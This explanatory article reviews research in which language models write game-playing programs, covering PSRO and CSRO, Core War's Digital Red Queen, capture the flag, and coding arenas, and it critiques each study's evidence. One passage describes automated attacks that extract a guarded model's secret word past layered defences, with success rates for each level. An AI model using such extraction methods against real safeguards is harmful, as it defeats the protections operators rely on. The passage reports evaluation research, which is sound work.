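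Longer matches need a larger pool. Suppose a match has 1,000 throws and the mixture picks one of the three constant programs before the first throw. A new program can play whatever beats its opponent's last move, so it averages zero on the first throw and wins the other 999. The uniform mixture of constant programs is therefore an equilibrium for one throw, but almost completely exploitable over 1,000. A program that picks a random move on every throw can't be exploited this way, but the search has to find it.

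*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), explains that PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium in a finite game if its oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable reply when one exists. In the worst case, the pool has to include every strategy in the game, as it does in one-throw rock-paper-scissors. In practice, researchers stop much earlier, and the mixture may then work only against the programs found so far. To reduce this risk, Lanctot and colleagues give every program in the pool a minimum probability, so that new programs also have to deal with opponents that the equilibrium would leave out.

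A growing pool of opponents may help even without the equilibrium step. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used language models to evolve programs for three-a-side capture the flag. An existing method, which used a fixed pool, produced programs that won 78% of games against opponents from that pool but only 34% against unseen ones. The new method adds each champion to the pool and gives more weight to the opponent it struggles with most. Its programs won about 74% against the familiar opponents and 62% against the unseen ones. Both methods used the same language model and 400 iterations, but the new one also played more games to confirm its results, so the growing pool may not account for the whole difference.

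### A language model as the oracle

The third step, finding a best response, is the hardest. Most versions of PSRO train a neural network by reinforcement learning, which can take millions of games and produces a strategy that people can't easily read. In 2025, Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues at Meta used a language model for this step instead. They call their version LLM-PSRO and demonstrate it on checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*.

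LLM-PSRO starts with a pool of three programs and estimates each payoff from 1,000 games. After computing the equilibrium, it builds a "Mixture Bot", which picks one program from the pool at random before each game. The language model reads the Mixture Bot's full code, including all the programs inside it, and writes several candidates to beat it. The candidate with the best results over 1,000 games joins the pool. The finished programs can't read each other's code during a game, unlike programs in the open-source games where program equilibrium arises.

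Bachrach and colleagues ran this loop 20 times with CodeLlama-7B, a small model, for five iterations each. By the end, the three original programs made up 37.5% of the pool but had only about 25% of the equilibrium probability. The researchers conclude from this that the new programs are stronger. This evidence is limited, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows. After one iteration, the original program's probability fell from 100% to zero, although paper is no better than rock in the full game. Testing against programs from outside the pool would give better evidence.

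Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, ran such tests at Google DeepMind. In their method, CSRO, Gemini 2.5 Pro adds one program to the pool in each of 20 iterations. Its prompt contains the rules and either the code of rival programs or descriptions of what they do. The researchers compared three ways to write the new program:

- One attempt: the model's first program joins the pool.
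- Repeated repair: if the first program loses to the mixture on average, the model sees its score and tries again, up to ten times.
- Evolutionary search: AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to modify programs, develops several groups of candidates in parallel and favours those that score best against the mixture.

Repeated repair stops as soon as a program breaks even, so the result may be far from a best response. A copy of any program in the equilibrium mixture would meet this standard, since each of those programs averages zero against the mixture. Evolutionary search keeps looking for higher scores, but it can't guarantee a best response either.

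### Forty-three rivals at rock-paper-scissors

Hennes and colleagues tested the final mixtures in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs written by people, mostly for two competitions in the early 2000s. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had turned this collection into a benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. Some programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. Others predict the opponent's next move in many ways and follow whichever method has worked best.

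A player's score in a match is its wins minus its losses. Its return is its average score against all 43 programs, and its measured exploitability is its average loss to the program that does best against it. The benchmark also subtracts the exploitability from the return to get a single combined measure.

| Player | Return | Measured exploitability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, one attempt, no information about rivals | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
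| CSRO, one attempt, descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, repeated repair, descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, repeated repair, code of top five rivals | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, evolutionary search, descriptions | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
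| Gemma 3 27B, choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, choosing every move | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Greenberg, the best of the 43 programs | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |

Evolutionary search produced the least exploitable of the CSRO mixtures but earned less than a third as much as repeated repair with code. Hennes and colleagues think this follows from the method's goal, because as weak programs disappear from the equilibrium, the search gains less by exploiting them and concentrates on avoiding losses to strong ones. Similarly, a player who chooses heads and tails equally often in matching pennies can't be exploited but doesn't gain from an opponent's mistakes.

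The order of the exploitability scores is uncertain, however. Evolutionary search scored 25.2 ± 20.3, and repeated repair with code scored 37.7 ± 10.6. Even a uniformly random player, whose true exploitability is zero, scored 9.3 in the benchmark's own tests because of noise.

Information about rivals made the programs much less vulnerable to heavy losses but didn't clearly help them win more. Without that information, the model's first attempts still earned 135.3, probably because it could already write a decent rock-paper-scissors program. But one of the 43 opponents beat the resulting mixture by 614 throws on average.

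It is less clear whether the model should see rivals' code or only descriptions. Hennes and colleagues tried showing all the rivals, the top five, or only those above a minimum probability. Descriptions gave a better combined score in all three cases when the model had one attempt, but code did better in two of the three with repeated repair. They suggest that a model can't take in so much code in one attempt but can use it over several.

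Showing the top five rivals usually worked better than applying a minimum probability. The equilibrium often puts nearly all the weight on the newest program, as it did on paper in the second iteration of the example. A minimum probability would then leave the model with only one rival to study, so it might write a program that beats that rival and little else.

Repeated repair with code scored 122.1, the best combined score among 14 versions of CSRO compared on the same 43 opponents. Choosing the best of 14 inflates the score somewhat. Hennes and colleagues also say that CSRO with repair or evolution was less exploitable than Gemma at every model size. This holds for the versions in the table, but four of the six versions with repeated repair scored worse than Gemma 3 27B.

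### How the baselines compare

Several simpler players did better than CSRO. One of them, the regret minimiser, uses no language model and shifts towards whichever simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move, would have earned the most so far. It had a higher return and lower measured exploitability than any CSRO mixture in the table.

Both language models that chose every move also had a higher combined score than the best CSRO mixture, although Gemma's lead was small. They predict the opponent's next move from the history and play the move that beats it, which takes 1,000 model calls per match. Repeated repair takes at most 220 calls to write all 20 programs, which can then play any number of matches.

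The poor result for PSRO with reinforcement learning doesn't show that neural networks are bad at this game. PopRL also uses reinforcement learning and came close to Greenberg, though it had trained against the same 43 programs it was tested on. To see how much this helped, Lanctot and colleagues trained a similar learner against 33 of the programs. It scored 120 to 130 a match against the other ten, compared with about 220 when it trained and played against all 43. Gemini also began with an advantage because, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge, its training data probably included strategies for such a well-known game.

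One of the programs Gemini wrote had a return of 238.3, which would have placed it third among the human entries. It runs 32 predictors at once. After each throw, it multiplies every predictor's score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the prediction was right, so recent results count more than old ones. Each predictor's vote on the opponent's next move is weighted by its score to the fifth power. A predictor that is right 60% of the time settles at an average score of about 40, and one that is right 40% of the time at about 27, so the better one's vote counts about 7.6 times as much.

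One predictor is designed for opponents that are also modelling the program. It uses whichever of several prediction methods has worked best against the opponent to predict the program's own next move, then predicts that the opponent will play whatever beats that move. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, modelled its opponents in a similar way.

All the exploitability scores in the table depend on which opponents were available. Lanctot and colleagues trained learners to beat each of the 43 programs and took the best result for each. On average, the strongest opponent in the collection exposed only about 75% as much exploitability as the trained learners did, and an opponent better than the learners might expose more.

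The gap is large for the Chinchilla player. Its worst average loss to any of the 43 programs was 45.8, but its true exploitability is 1,000, the maximum, because it always makes the same move after the same history. An opponent with a copy of the model could predict every move and win all 1,000 throws.

### Leduc hold'em

Hennes and colleagues also tested CSRO in matches of 100 hands of Leduc hold'em. Each player gets one private card, a shared card appears after the first round of betting, and a second round follows. Players can bluff and learn their opponent's habits from one hand to the next. Every CSRO version used descriptions of the rivals.

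There were only three test opponents. One uses an almost exact equilibrium strategy, computed with the CFR+ algorithm. The second always calls, and the third folds whenever it can. The table gives the average winnings per match.

| Player | Against equilibrium | Against always call | Against always fold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, evolutionary search | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| CSRO, repeated repair | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
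| CSRO, one attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

Of the methods that built a pool, evolutionary search had the highest average here and lost the least to the equilibrium player. It won much more than the equilibrium strategy did against the player that always calls, but less against the one that always folds.

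The best single program, which averaged 77.8, estimates how often its opponent folds. If f is the chance of a fold, the expected value of a raise is roughly

f × (the pot) + (1 − f) × (the expected result if the opponent calls)

Against a player that always calls, f is close to zero, so the program stops bluffing and raises only with strong cards, while against one that always folds, f is close to one and the program raises with any cards. An opponent could exploit this by folding often at first and then calling the bluffs, but none of the three test opponents changes its strategy.

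Hennes and colleagues measure exploitability by the worst result against these three opponents, which always came from the equilibrium player. This is a poor test, because an equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of playing uniformly at random, so the same test would find no exploitability. The small loss of 4.4 shows that the evolved mixture plays competently against a strong opponent, but another opponent might win far more from it.

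### When no better reply turns up

In small games, a computer can find the exact best response by checking every possible course of play. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, where a language model redesigned the equilibrium step of PSRO rather than the oracle. Because the payoffs and best responses were exact, the researchers could attribute differences in exploitability to the new way of choosing mixtures.

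For larger games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trains an opponent to beat a given player and measures how much the opponent wins. This method found ways to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm known for its strength at chess and Go. The opponent's winnings prove that the player is at least that exploitable. If the opponent fails to win, the player may be safe, or the training may have missed a weakness.

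The same uncertainty applies when a language model searches for the reply. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a PSRO loop to improve programs for practical tasks such as planning delivery routes. Programs on one side of the pool solve problems, and programs on the other generate difficult ones. After eight iterations, the solvers did better on varied and unfamiliar problems than solvers that the same search had developed on a fixed set.

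Ke and colleagues track progress by having a language model look for a better program on each side and adding up the two gains. The total may fall because the mixtures have become harder to exploit, or because the model fails to find a better reply that exists.

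## Arms races, cycles and strategies nobody specified

A program can beat its predecessor without being better in general, so a search that keeps finding better replies may not be making progress. In the matching-pennies chase, every reply beat the program it responded to, yet after four rounds both players were playing heads again.

In an arms race, each side revises its program in response to the other, and both programs end up stronger than they began, including against outside opponents. Two other patterns can produce the same result in the latest match. In a cycle, the programs return to strategies they had abandoned. In specialisation, a program gets better at beating one rival but no better, or even worse, against others.

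To tell the patterns apart, researchers have to keep the old programs and find some unfamiliar ones.

| Pattern | Against the rival's current program | Against the rival's old programs | Against unfamiliar programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress | wins | wins | wins more often than earlier versions |
| Cycle | wins | loses to some that earlier versions beat | no lasting change |
| Specialisation | wins | may win | no better, or worse |

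A program can beat every earlier version of its rival and still lose to programs it has never faced. The earlier versions were each built from the one before, so they may share a weakness that other programs don't have.

Some cycles are due to chance. Without ties, the three matches among any three programs can turn out in eight ways, and two of those are cycles. If coin flips decided every match among ten programs, about 30 of the 120 trios would form cycles. A few cycles among programs of similar strength therefore don't show that the agents are cycling through strategies.

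### Core War

In Core War, programs share one memory and try to make each other crash. Players call the programs warriors and write them in Redcode, a language in which each line is one basic instruction. *Digital Red Queen*, a January 2026 study by Sakana AI and MIT, uses a ring of 8,000 memory cells that hold one instruction each. The simulator puts each program at a random position in the ring. Each program starts with one process, which steps through memory and executes instructions, and can create more processes with the SPL instruction. A process dies when it executes DAT, and a program is out when its last process dies.

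The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a program can copy itself, rewrite itself, or place a DAT instruction where a rival's process is about to execute.

Corewar Docs' *Strategies* gives the code of Dwarf, a four-line program by the game's co-inventor A. K. Dewdney. Dwarf adds four to an address, copies a DAT there and jumps back to the start. In a ring of 8,000 cells, it places 2,000 of these "bombs" in 6,000 turns, and its three working instructions always lie in the gaps between them. Dwarf will hit any program of four or more lines that stays in one place.

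Players have long known three basic strategies that tend to beat one another in a circle.

| Strategy | Method | Tends to beat | Tends to lose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber ("stone") | Scatters bombs without looking | Scanners | Replicators |
| Replicator ("paper") | Copies itself and runs all the copies | Bombers | Scanners |
| Scanner ("scissors") | Looks for a rival's code, then attacks it | Replicators | Bombers |

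A replicator survives bombing because the loss of one copy doesn't stop the others. But a scanner can plant SPL instructions in it, which make it create useless processes. A program's processes share its turns, so the useful ones slow down, and the scanner then wipes the memory. Scanners have trouble with bombers, whose scattered bombs look like enemy code. Scanners also tend to be long, which makes them easy to hit.

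### How Digital Red Queen works

The algorithm takes its name from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run just to stay in the same place. Biologists use the term "Red Queen" to describe species that have to go on evolving just to keep up with other species.

Digital Red Queen starts with one program, w₀. In round t, it searches for a program that does well in a shared battle with the earlier champions, w₀ to w_(t−1). It then freezes the winner and adds it to the list of champions.

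The researchers score a battle with a fitness formula. In a battle of N programs that lasts T steps, the programs still alive at each step share N/T points equally:

fitness(i) = sum over steps τ = 1 to T of (N/T) × A_i(τ) / [A_1(τ) + … + A_N(τ)]

Here A_i(τ) is 1 if program i is alive at step τ and 0 if it is dead. Suppose two programs fight and one dies halfway. There are 2/T points to share at each step.

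- First half: each program gets 1/T per step for T/2 steps, or 0.5.
- Second half: the survivor gets 2/T per step for T/2 steps, or 1.

The survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. If the loser had died after a tenth of the battle, the scores would have been 1.9 and 0.1, so an earlier kill is worth more. Two programs that both survive to the end tie at 1 each.

Under this formula, a program that is hard to kill can also gain from a fight between others when there are more than two programs. If one of three programs dies halfway, the other two score 1.25 each, even if only one of them did any damage.

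Within each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new programs and changes existing ones. It is given a Redcode manual, some example programs and an instruction to write a new program or improve an existing one. It is not shown the opponents or any battle results. The adaptation therefore comes from the search, which tries many changes and keeps the ones that score well, rather than from a coding agent reading the logs and working out why it lost.

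The search uses MAP-Elites, which preserves variety by sorting programs into a grid according to how many processes they create and how much of the memory they touch. Each cell keeps only its fittest program. A mediocre scanner can therefore stay in the collection even if every replicator scores higher, and a later change may make it strong. When the researchers put all programs into a single cell, the search produced weaker champions, especially in later rounds.

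### From specialists to generalists

The researchers first ran the search for one round against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the 294, but they were specialists, and each beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Programs the model wrote in one attempt did worse, beating 1.7% on average.

The collective figure of 96.3% counts a human program as matched if any evolved program beats or ties it, which is an easy condition to meet. If each evolved program beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, independently of the others, ten of them would cover 1 − 0.721¹⁰ = 96.2% of the human programs. In practice, the evolved programs overlap more in which opponents they beat or tie, but there were hundreds of them. The collective figure therefore can't show that each program beat the target it evolved against.

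In the main experiment, the researchers started a run of many rounds from each of 96 human-written programs. They tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human programs and defined a champion's generality as the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds. One champion, chosen as an example of a strong program, beat 254 of the 317 and tied 14, for a generality of 84.5%.

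This is evidence of real progress, because each run began with one human program and its programs then fought only the run's own champions. It is less clear how much of the progress came from the changing opponents. Every round started with the earlier champions in the grid, so a late champion came from many rounds of search, while the specialists came from one. Running the search for just as long against a fixed target would separate the effect of changing opponents from the effect of longer search.

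Generality also rose when the only opponent in each round was the latest champion. Progress therefore did not require a long history of opponents, though such a history clearly affected cycles.

### Fewer cycles with a longer memory

The researchers counted the trios of champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles were 77% less common when each new program had to compete against as many as ten earlier champions instead of one.

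If program c has to beat only b, the latest champion, then losing to the earlier program a does not lower its score. If a is also in the battle, losing to it does lower c's score. Some cycles remain because the search rewards a high score in the shared battle rather than a win over each opponent separately.

Part of the drop could also come from ties, since a cycle requires three clear wins. Programs that are hard to kill often tie, and the fitness formula favours survival when many programs share the memory. A trio with a tie doesn't count as a cycle, but it doesn't rank the programs by strength either.

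### Alike in behaviour but not in code

The 96 runs started from different programs, but their champions behaved more alike as the rounds went on. The researchers compared the champions' behaviour by measuring each one's fitness against 317 human test programs.

*Digital Red Queen* also compared the programs' source code using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. By this measure, the champions' code stayed as varied as before. In its summary of the paper, Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

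The embeddings contain information about how well a program plays. A linear model using them explained 46% of the variation in generality among programs left out of its training. But the embeddings may also reflect the names and comments that the language model writes into the code, which have no effect on a battle.

The champions' similar behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that they settled on one strategy. If two programs each beat 80% of the same opponents, at least 60% of those opponents must lose to both, whatever methods the programs use. The champions' results would therefore converge somewhat just because they all became strong.

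The effect is also weak. It doesn't appear in every run and becomes visible only when the researchers combine many runs. The curve they fitted levels off so slowly that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Within a single run, the champions also changed less from one round to the next. The researchers partly expected this, since a new champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth.

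### A race in which only the newcomer moves

Digital Red Queen produces a single line of champions, each developed to counter earlier ones that are never updated. The process resembles an arms race because the set of opponents keeps changing, but an old champion can't be revised to counter a new one. In CodeClash, the loser of one round can submit a counter in the next.

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, came closer to that situation by running four searches side by side with the same code. After each round, every search sent its champion to the other three, which added it to their opponents and, if its behavior was new to them, to their grids. The researchers compared four copies of one model with four different models, and with a single search that made about as many model calls in total. The table gives the peak generality of the champions from each model's search.

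| Model | One search | Four searches, one model | Four searches, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

The mix of models did best in every row. But each condition had only a few runs, and results in the mixed condition typically varied by 5 to 9 points from run to run, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The last column also doesn't measure the models separately. Haiku's search receives the other models' champions, so its best program may descend from one that Sonnet wrote.

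The evidence that mixing models adds variety is clearer. When Donaghy and Rastogi merged the four grids, programs from different models filled 80.6% of the cells, compared with 59.0% for four copies of one model and 63.0% for a single search.

### Progress and luck in capture the flag

Noise can also make a search appear to progress. In the June 2026 capture-the-flag study by Li and colleagues, a quick test of three games per opponent was almost useless for ranking programs, because its scores correlated at only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. A search that promotes the winners of such a test will mostly promote lucky programs.

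FAMOU uses a quick test only for rough sorting and plays 20 games per opponent before it accepts a champion. The champion then joins the opponent pool. FAMOU also finds the opponent that the champion beats least often and doubles that opponent's weight in the score. If five opponents count for 20% each, the hardest one rises to 40% and the other four fall to 15% each.

FAMOU's programs beat unseen opponents more often than those of two systems with fixed pools, but the systems differ in other ways too. To find out how much each step contributed, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a combined score:

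0.7 × (win rate) + 0.3 × min(1, max(0, average winning margin) / 5)

| Version | Combined score |
|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.521 |
| Without adding champions to the pool | 0.450 |
| Without extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
| Without the 20-game test | 0.385 |
| Without any of the three | 0.432 |

The 20-game test seems to matter most, and removing it alone hurt performance more than removing all three steps. This may be because unreliable testing fills the pool with weak "champions" that mislead the search. But each row in the table comes from a single run. In the main comparison, three runs of the full version with the same language model had a standard deviation of 0.108, larger than every drop in the table except the 20-game test's.

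Li and colleagues describe long plateaus with sudden breakthroughs, such as one run's jump from 0.377 to 0.617. But their graph shows the best program found so far, and a running best rises in steps even when the underlying search improves smoothly.

Like the starting programs, some of the unseen opponents assigned roles by auction or steered around opponents in a swirling pattern, so their style was not entirely new. Better evidence of general strength comes from an outside competition, where an evolved program finished first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation.

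### What "emergent" can mean

One of the champions in *Digital Red Queen*, which the model named Ring Warrior Enhanced v9, both replicates and drops bombs. Nobody had asked for this combination, and researchers often call such a strategy emergent. The word can mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

- **New to the run:** the programs that the search started with don't contain the strategy. Reading them is enough to check.
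- **New to the model:** the language model would not have written the strategy without the search. Researchers can ask the model for many programs without giving it any results. If the strategy never appears, that is some evidence, but the model may know it and see no reason to use it.
- **New to the field:** no person has used the strategy before. Only a search of what people have written, preferably with help from experts, can support this.

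Core War players had already combined replication with bombing. *Strategy*, a guide for players, lists "paper/stone" among the established hybrids and explains that the added bomber helps against other replicators. Corewar Docs prints the code of Silk, a replicator that also scatters bombs. Such guides are on the public web, so they may have been in the model's training data. The combination may even have been in the run from the start, because the runs began with human programs, which often replicate or drop bombs.

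The researchers never described the combined strategy to the model, but their choice of grid may also have helped it emerge. MAP-Elites sorts programs by how many processes they create and how much memory they touch. Replicators create many processes and bombers touch a lot of memory, so the grid reserves places for programs that do both, even if they aren't very strong.

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim about capture the flag. They list six tactics that the model added and say the starting programs contained none of them. In one, a player simulates 23 possible headings for the next 1.5 seconds and picks the best. They note that this tactic adapts a 1997 method for keeping robots from hitting obstacles, so it is not new to the field.

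The strategy is new to the run only if one defines it narrowly, because one of the four starting programs already looked ahead, using beam search to plan the way home with the flag. The appendix gives a different starting point, a single 217-line program with no advanced tactics, which would make the claim that the strategy is new more convincing.

### Testing what the model already knew

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, included a direct test of what a model can do without feedback. In self-play, a strategy improves by competing with current or earlier versions of itself. Here a language model writes programs for both sides of a contest, and the researchers compared four ways to organise the work:

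| Method | What the model sees | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | the current programs and their result | one program per side |
| Novelty search | programs from both sides, a result and similar programs | every program that is different enough |
| Quality-diversity | the same as novelty search | different programs, and the better of two similar ones |
| Open loop | the previous program only | one program per side |

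The first contest is Car Tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader across an unlimited plane for up to 1,000 steps. The pursuer moves about 1.7 times as fast but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn at will. If the pursuer catches the evader at step n, the evader scores n/1000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1000. Each method had GPT-4o write 250 programs per side, starting from a pursuer that heads straight for the evader and an evader that turns at random.

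The programs used a wide range of techniques. Some pursuers estimated the evader's path with Kalman filters, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, and others searched through possible future moves. The best pursuers from every method matched or beat the human-designed ones. For evaders, only the vanilla and quality-diversity methods matched the best human design, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

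The open-loop pursuers did well without any feedback, so good pursuit strategies were probably not new to the model. Dharna and colleagues suggest the same explanation, since textbooks and public code cover these techniques thoroughly. The language model supplied most of the ideas. When the researchers replaced it with random edits to the code, no program ran. When they used edits they had designed by hand, about half the programs ran, but almost all of them were alike.

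A program can also contain a famous technique without using it well. One evader uses Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards which action to take in each situation. In the published code, its reward is minus its distance from the pursuer. The reward therefore rises as the evader gets closer, so it learns to run towards the pursuer.

To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues placed the programs on a map with 625 cells, based on embeddings of their code. Novelty search and quality-diversity filled significantly more cells than the other two methods. But these two methods use the same kind of embedding to decide which programs to compare when judging novelty, so the measure favours them. Programs with different code can also behave alike, as the Core War runs show.

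The second contest, Gandalf, gave a different result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the attacking programs, each of which sends one message to a language model that guards a secret word, then tries to extract the word from the reply. The defences have seven levels, and the table gives the median win rate over four runs for the harder ones.

| Defence | Quality-diversity | Vanilla | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
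| Level 3: blocks replies that contain the word | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Level 4: a model checks the reply | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Level 5: blocks requests with certain words | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Level 6: a model checks the request | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Level 7: all four checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made a large difference here. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the successful attacks were probably not in the model's training data, but the comparison doesn't show that. The other methods gave the model feedback on which level had stopped its last program, and the open-loop version did not. In the open-loop version, the model may have been able to disguise a request but had no information showing that it needed to.

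Dharna and colleagues then had the model write new defences. Within ten attempts, every method, including the open loop, had stopped all 18 test attackers. Those attackers stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to the new defences.

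## Contests with unequal roles, and agents that tamper with the match

In some contests one agent sets a problem and the other has to solve it. If the setter were scored only on the solver's failures, its best strategy would be to set an impossible task, which every solver would fail regardless of skill. The arena therefore has to reward tasks that are hard but valid.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, put this into the setter's payoff. They train one language model both to put bugs into real codebases and to repair them. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the setter receives

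- −1 if the bug fails automatic validity checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The setter earns the most from bugs that the solver fixes only occasionally. It receives 0.82 for a bug that the solver fixes in a tenth of its attempts, but only 0.1 for one fixed in half of them. A bug that the solver never fixes is penalized almost as heavily as an invalid one.

That limit is hard to hit. If the solver has a 5% chance of fixing a bug and makes eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail and the setter is penalized for a nearly ideal task. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the setter for validity alone, training worked almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the setter too little information about what makes a bug hard.

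Other systems give the setter more information. In *Code-A1* (2026), the model that writes tests reads the rival's solution first. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains its bug writer on examples built from tasks that the solver has just failed. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), the setter makes data-analysis tasks harder until agents struggle, and the benchmark also checks whether agents failed because the tasks were hard or because they had a defect such as missing information.

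### SwingArena: patches against tests

*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a human-written patch to keep the contest valid. Both models receive a real bug report from a public software project. The submitter writes a patch, and the reviewer writes a test meant to expose a flaw in it. The submitter scores +1 if its patch passes every check, including the reviewer's test, and −1 otherwise. The reviewer scores +1 if its test rejects the submitter's patch, but −1 if the test also rejects the human-written patch for the same bug. The arena also discards reviewers' tests that change the project's code or give different results from run to run.

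A battle has ten rounds, and each model plays each role in five of them. Xu and colleagues used four models from 2024 and 400 bug reports, 100 each in C++, Python, Rust and Go. The table shows each model's results averaged over its battles against all four models, including itself.

| Model | Checks its patches passed | Its tests that accepted the human patch | Published win rate as submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
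| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 59.5% | 65.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 95.5% |

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o excels at aggressive patching, while DeepSeek and Gemini put correctness first. The results hardly support this, because GPT-4o ties for the lowest win rate as submitter, and the share of checks passed by each model's patches differs by less than four percentage points between models. GPT-4o's own share varied more than that, from 55% to 68% depending on its opponent, even though it excludes the opponent's tests.

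The published win rates are doubtful. A submitter is supposed to win only if its patch passes every check, so a model that won 94% of its battles would have to pass at least 94% of the checks on average. In all 16 pairings, the win rate equals one minus the gap between the two models' pass rates. For example, when GPT-4o submits and Claude reviews, the pass rates are 0.65 and 0.55, and the win rate is 0.90. The win rate therefore seems to measure how close the two pass rates are, not who won. Xu and colleagues also warn that a high win rate may just mean the tests are weak.

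The share of bugs fixed in at least one of three attempts ranged from 55% for Claude to 59% for DeepSeek. Xu and colleagues also sorted 100 failures by cause. GPT-4o more often fixed one file without updating related ones, while Claude more often broke style rules. With only about 25 failures per model, a few cases could produce these differences.

### SWE-Duel: the agents write the tasks

SwingArena's difficulty depends on a stock of bugs that people reported. Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Duel*, remove that limit by having the competing agents write the tasks. Each agent takes both roles, and creates a task in three sessions that share no memory:

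1. The setter adds a working feature to a real codebase, with a description and tests.
2. A second session puts a fault into the feature and writes tests that fail because of it. Every other test must still pass.
3. A third session of the same agent has to repair the feature without knowing about the fault. If it can't, the arena rejects the task.

The solver receives the codebase, the description, the new code and the feature's tests. Its instructions are to review the code as an ordinary contribution, and they don't mention a fault. The tests from step 2 stay sealed until scoring. Write S = 1 if a set of tests passes and S = 0 if any test in it fails. The solver's score is then

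S(existing tests) × S(feature tests) × S(sealed tests)

and the setter gets one minus that. Returning the code unchanged fails the sealed tests. Reverting the contribution would remove the fault, but it would also remove the feature, so the feature tests would fail. To win, the solver has to repair the faulty part and keep the rest.

Minn and colleagues ran 50 matches on 15 codebases. Each participant is a model with a particular set of tools. It gets up to five attempts to write one valid task per codebase. If all five fail, its opponent automatically wins that turn. The win rates below include these automatic wins.

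| Participant | Valid tasks (of 15) | Wins as setter | Wins as solver | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 13 | 11.3% | 98.7% | +2.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 27.3% | 88.7% | +2.46 |
| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 10.4% | 97.0% | +2.13 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 15.6% | 90.4% | +1.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 18.5% | 91.9% | +1.50 |
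| GLM-5.2, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 14.8% | 89.6% | +1.19 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 13.3% | 91.1% | +0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 15 | 7.3% | 87.3% | −1.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, mini-swe-agent | 7 | 6.7% | 79.3% | −2.60 |
| MiniMax M3, mini-swe-agent | 5 | 2.0% | 74.7% | −3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 10 | 2.7% | 72.0% | −4.55 |

The ratings use the same model as Elo on a different scale, and the leader's margin of 0.36 implies a 59% chance of beating the runner-up in a match. No two neighbours in the ranking are clearly distinguishable. Counting single turns instead of whole matches puts Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent first and GPT-5.5 with Codex fourth. GPT-5.5 is clearly the stronger solver and Opus is probably the stronger setter, so the order depends on how the arena combines the two roles.

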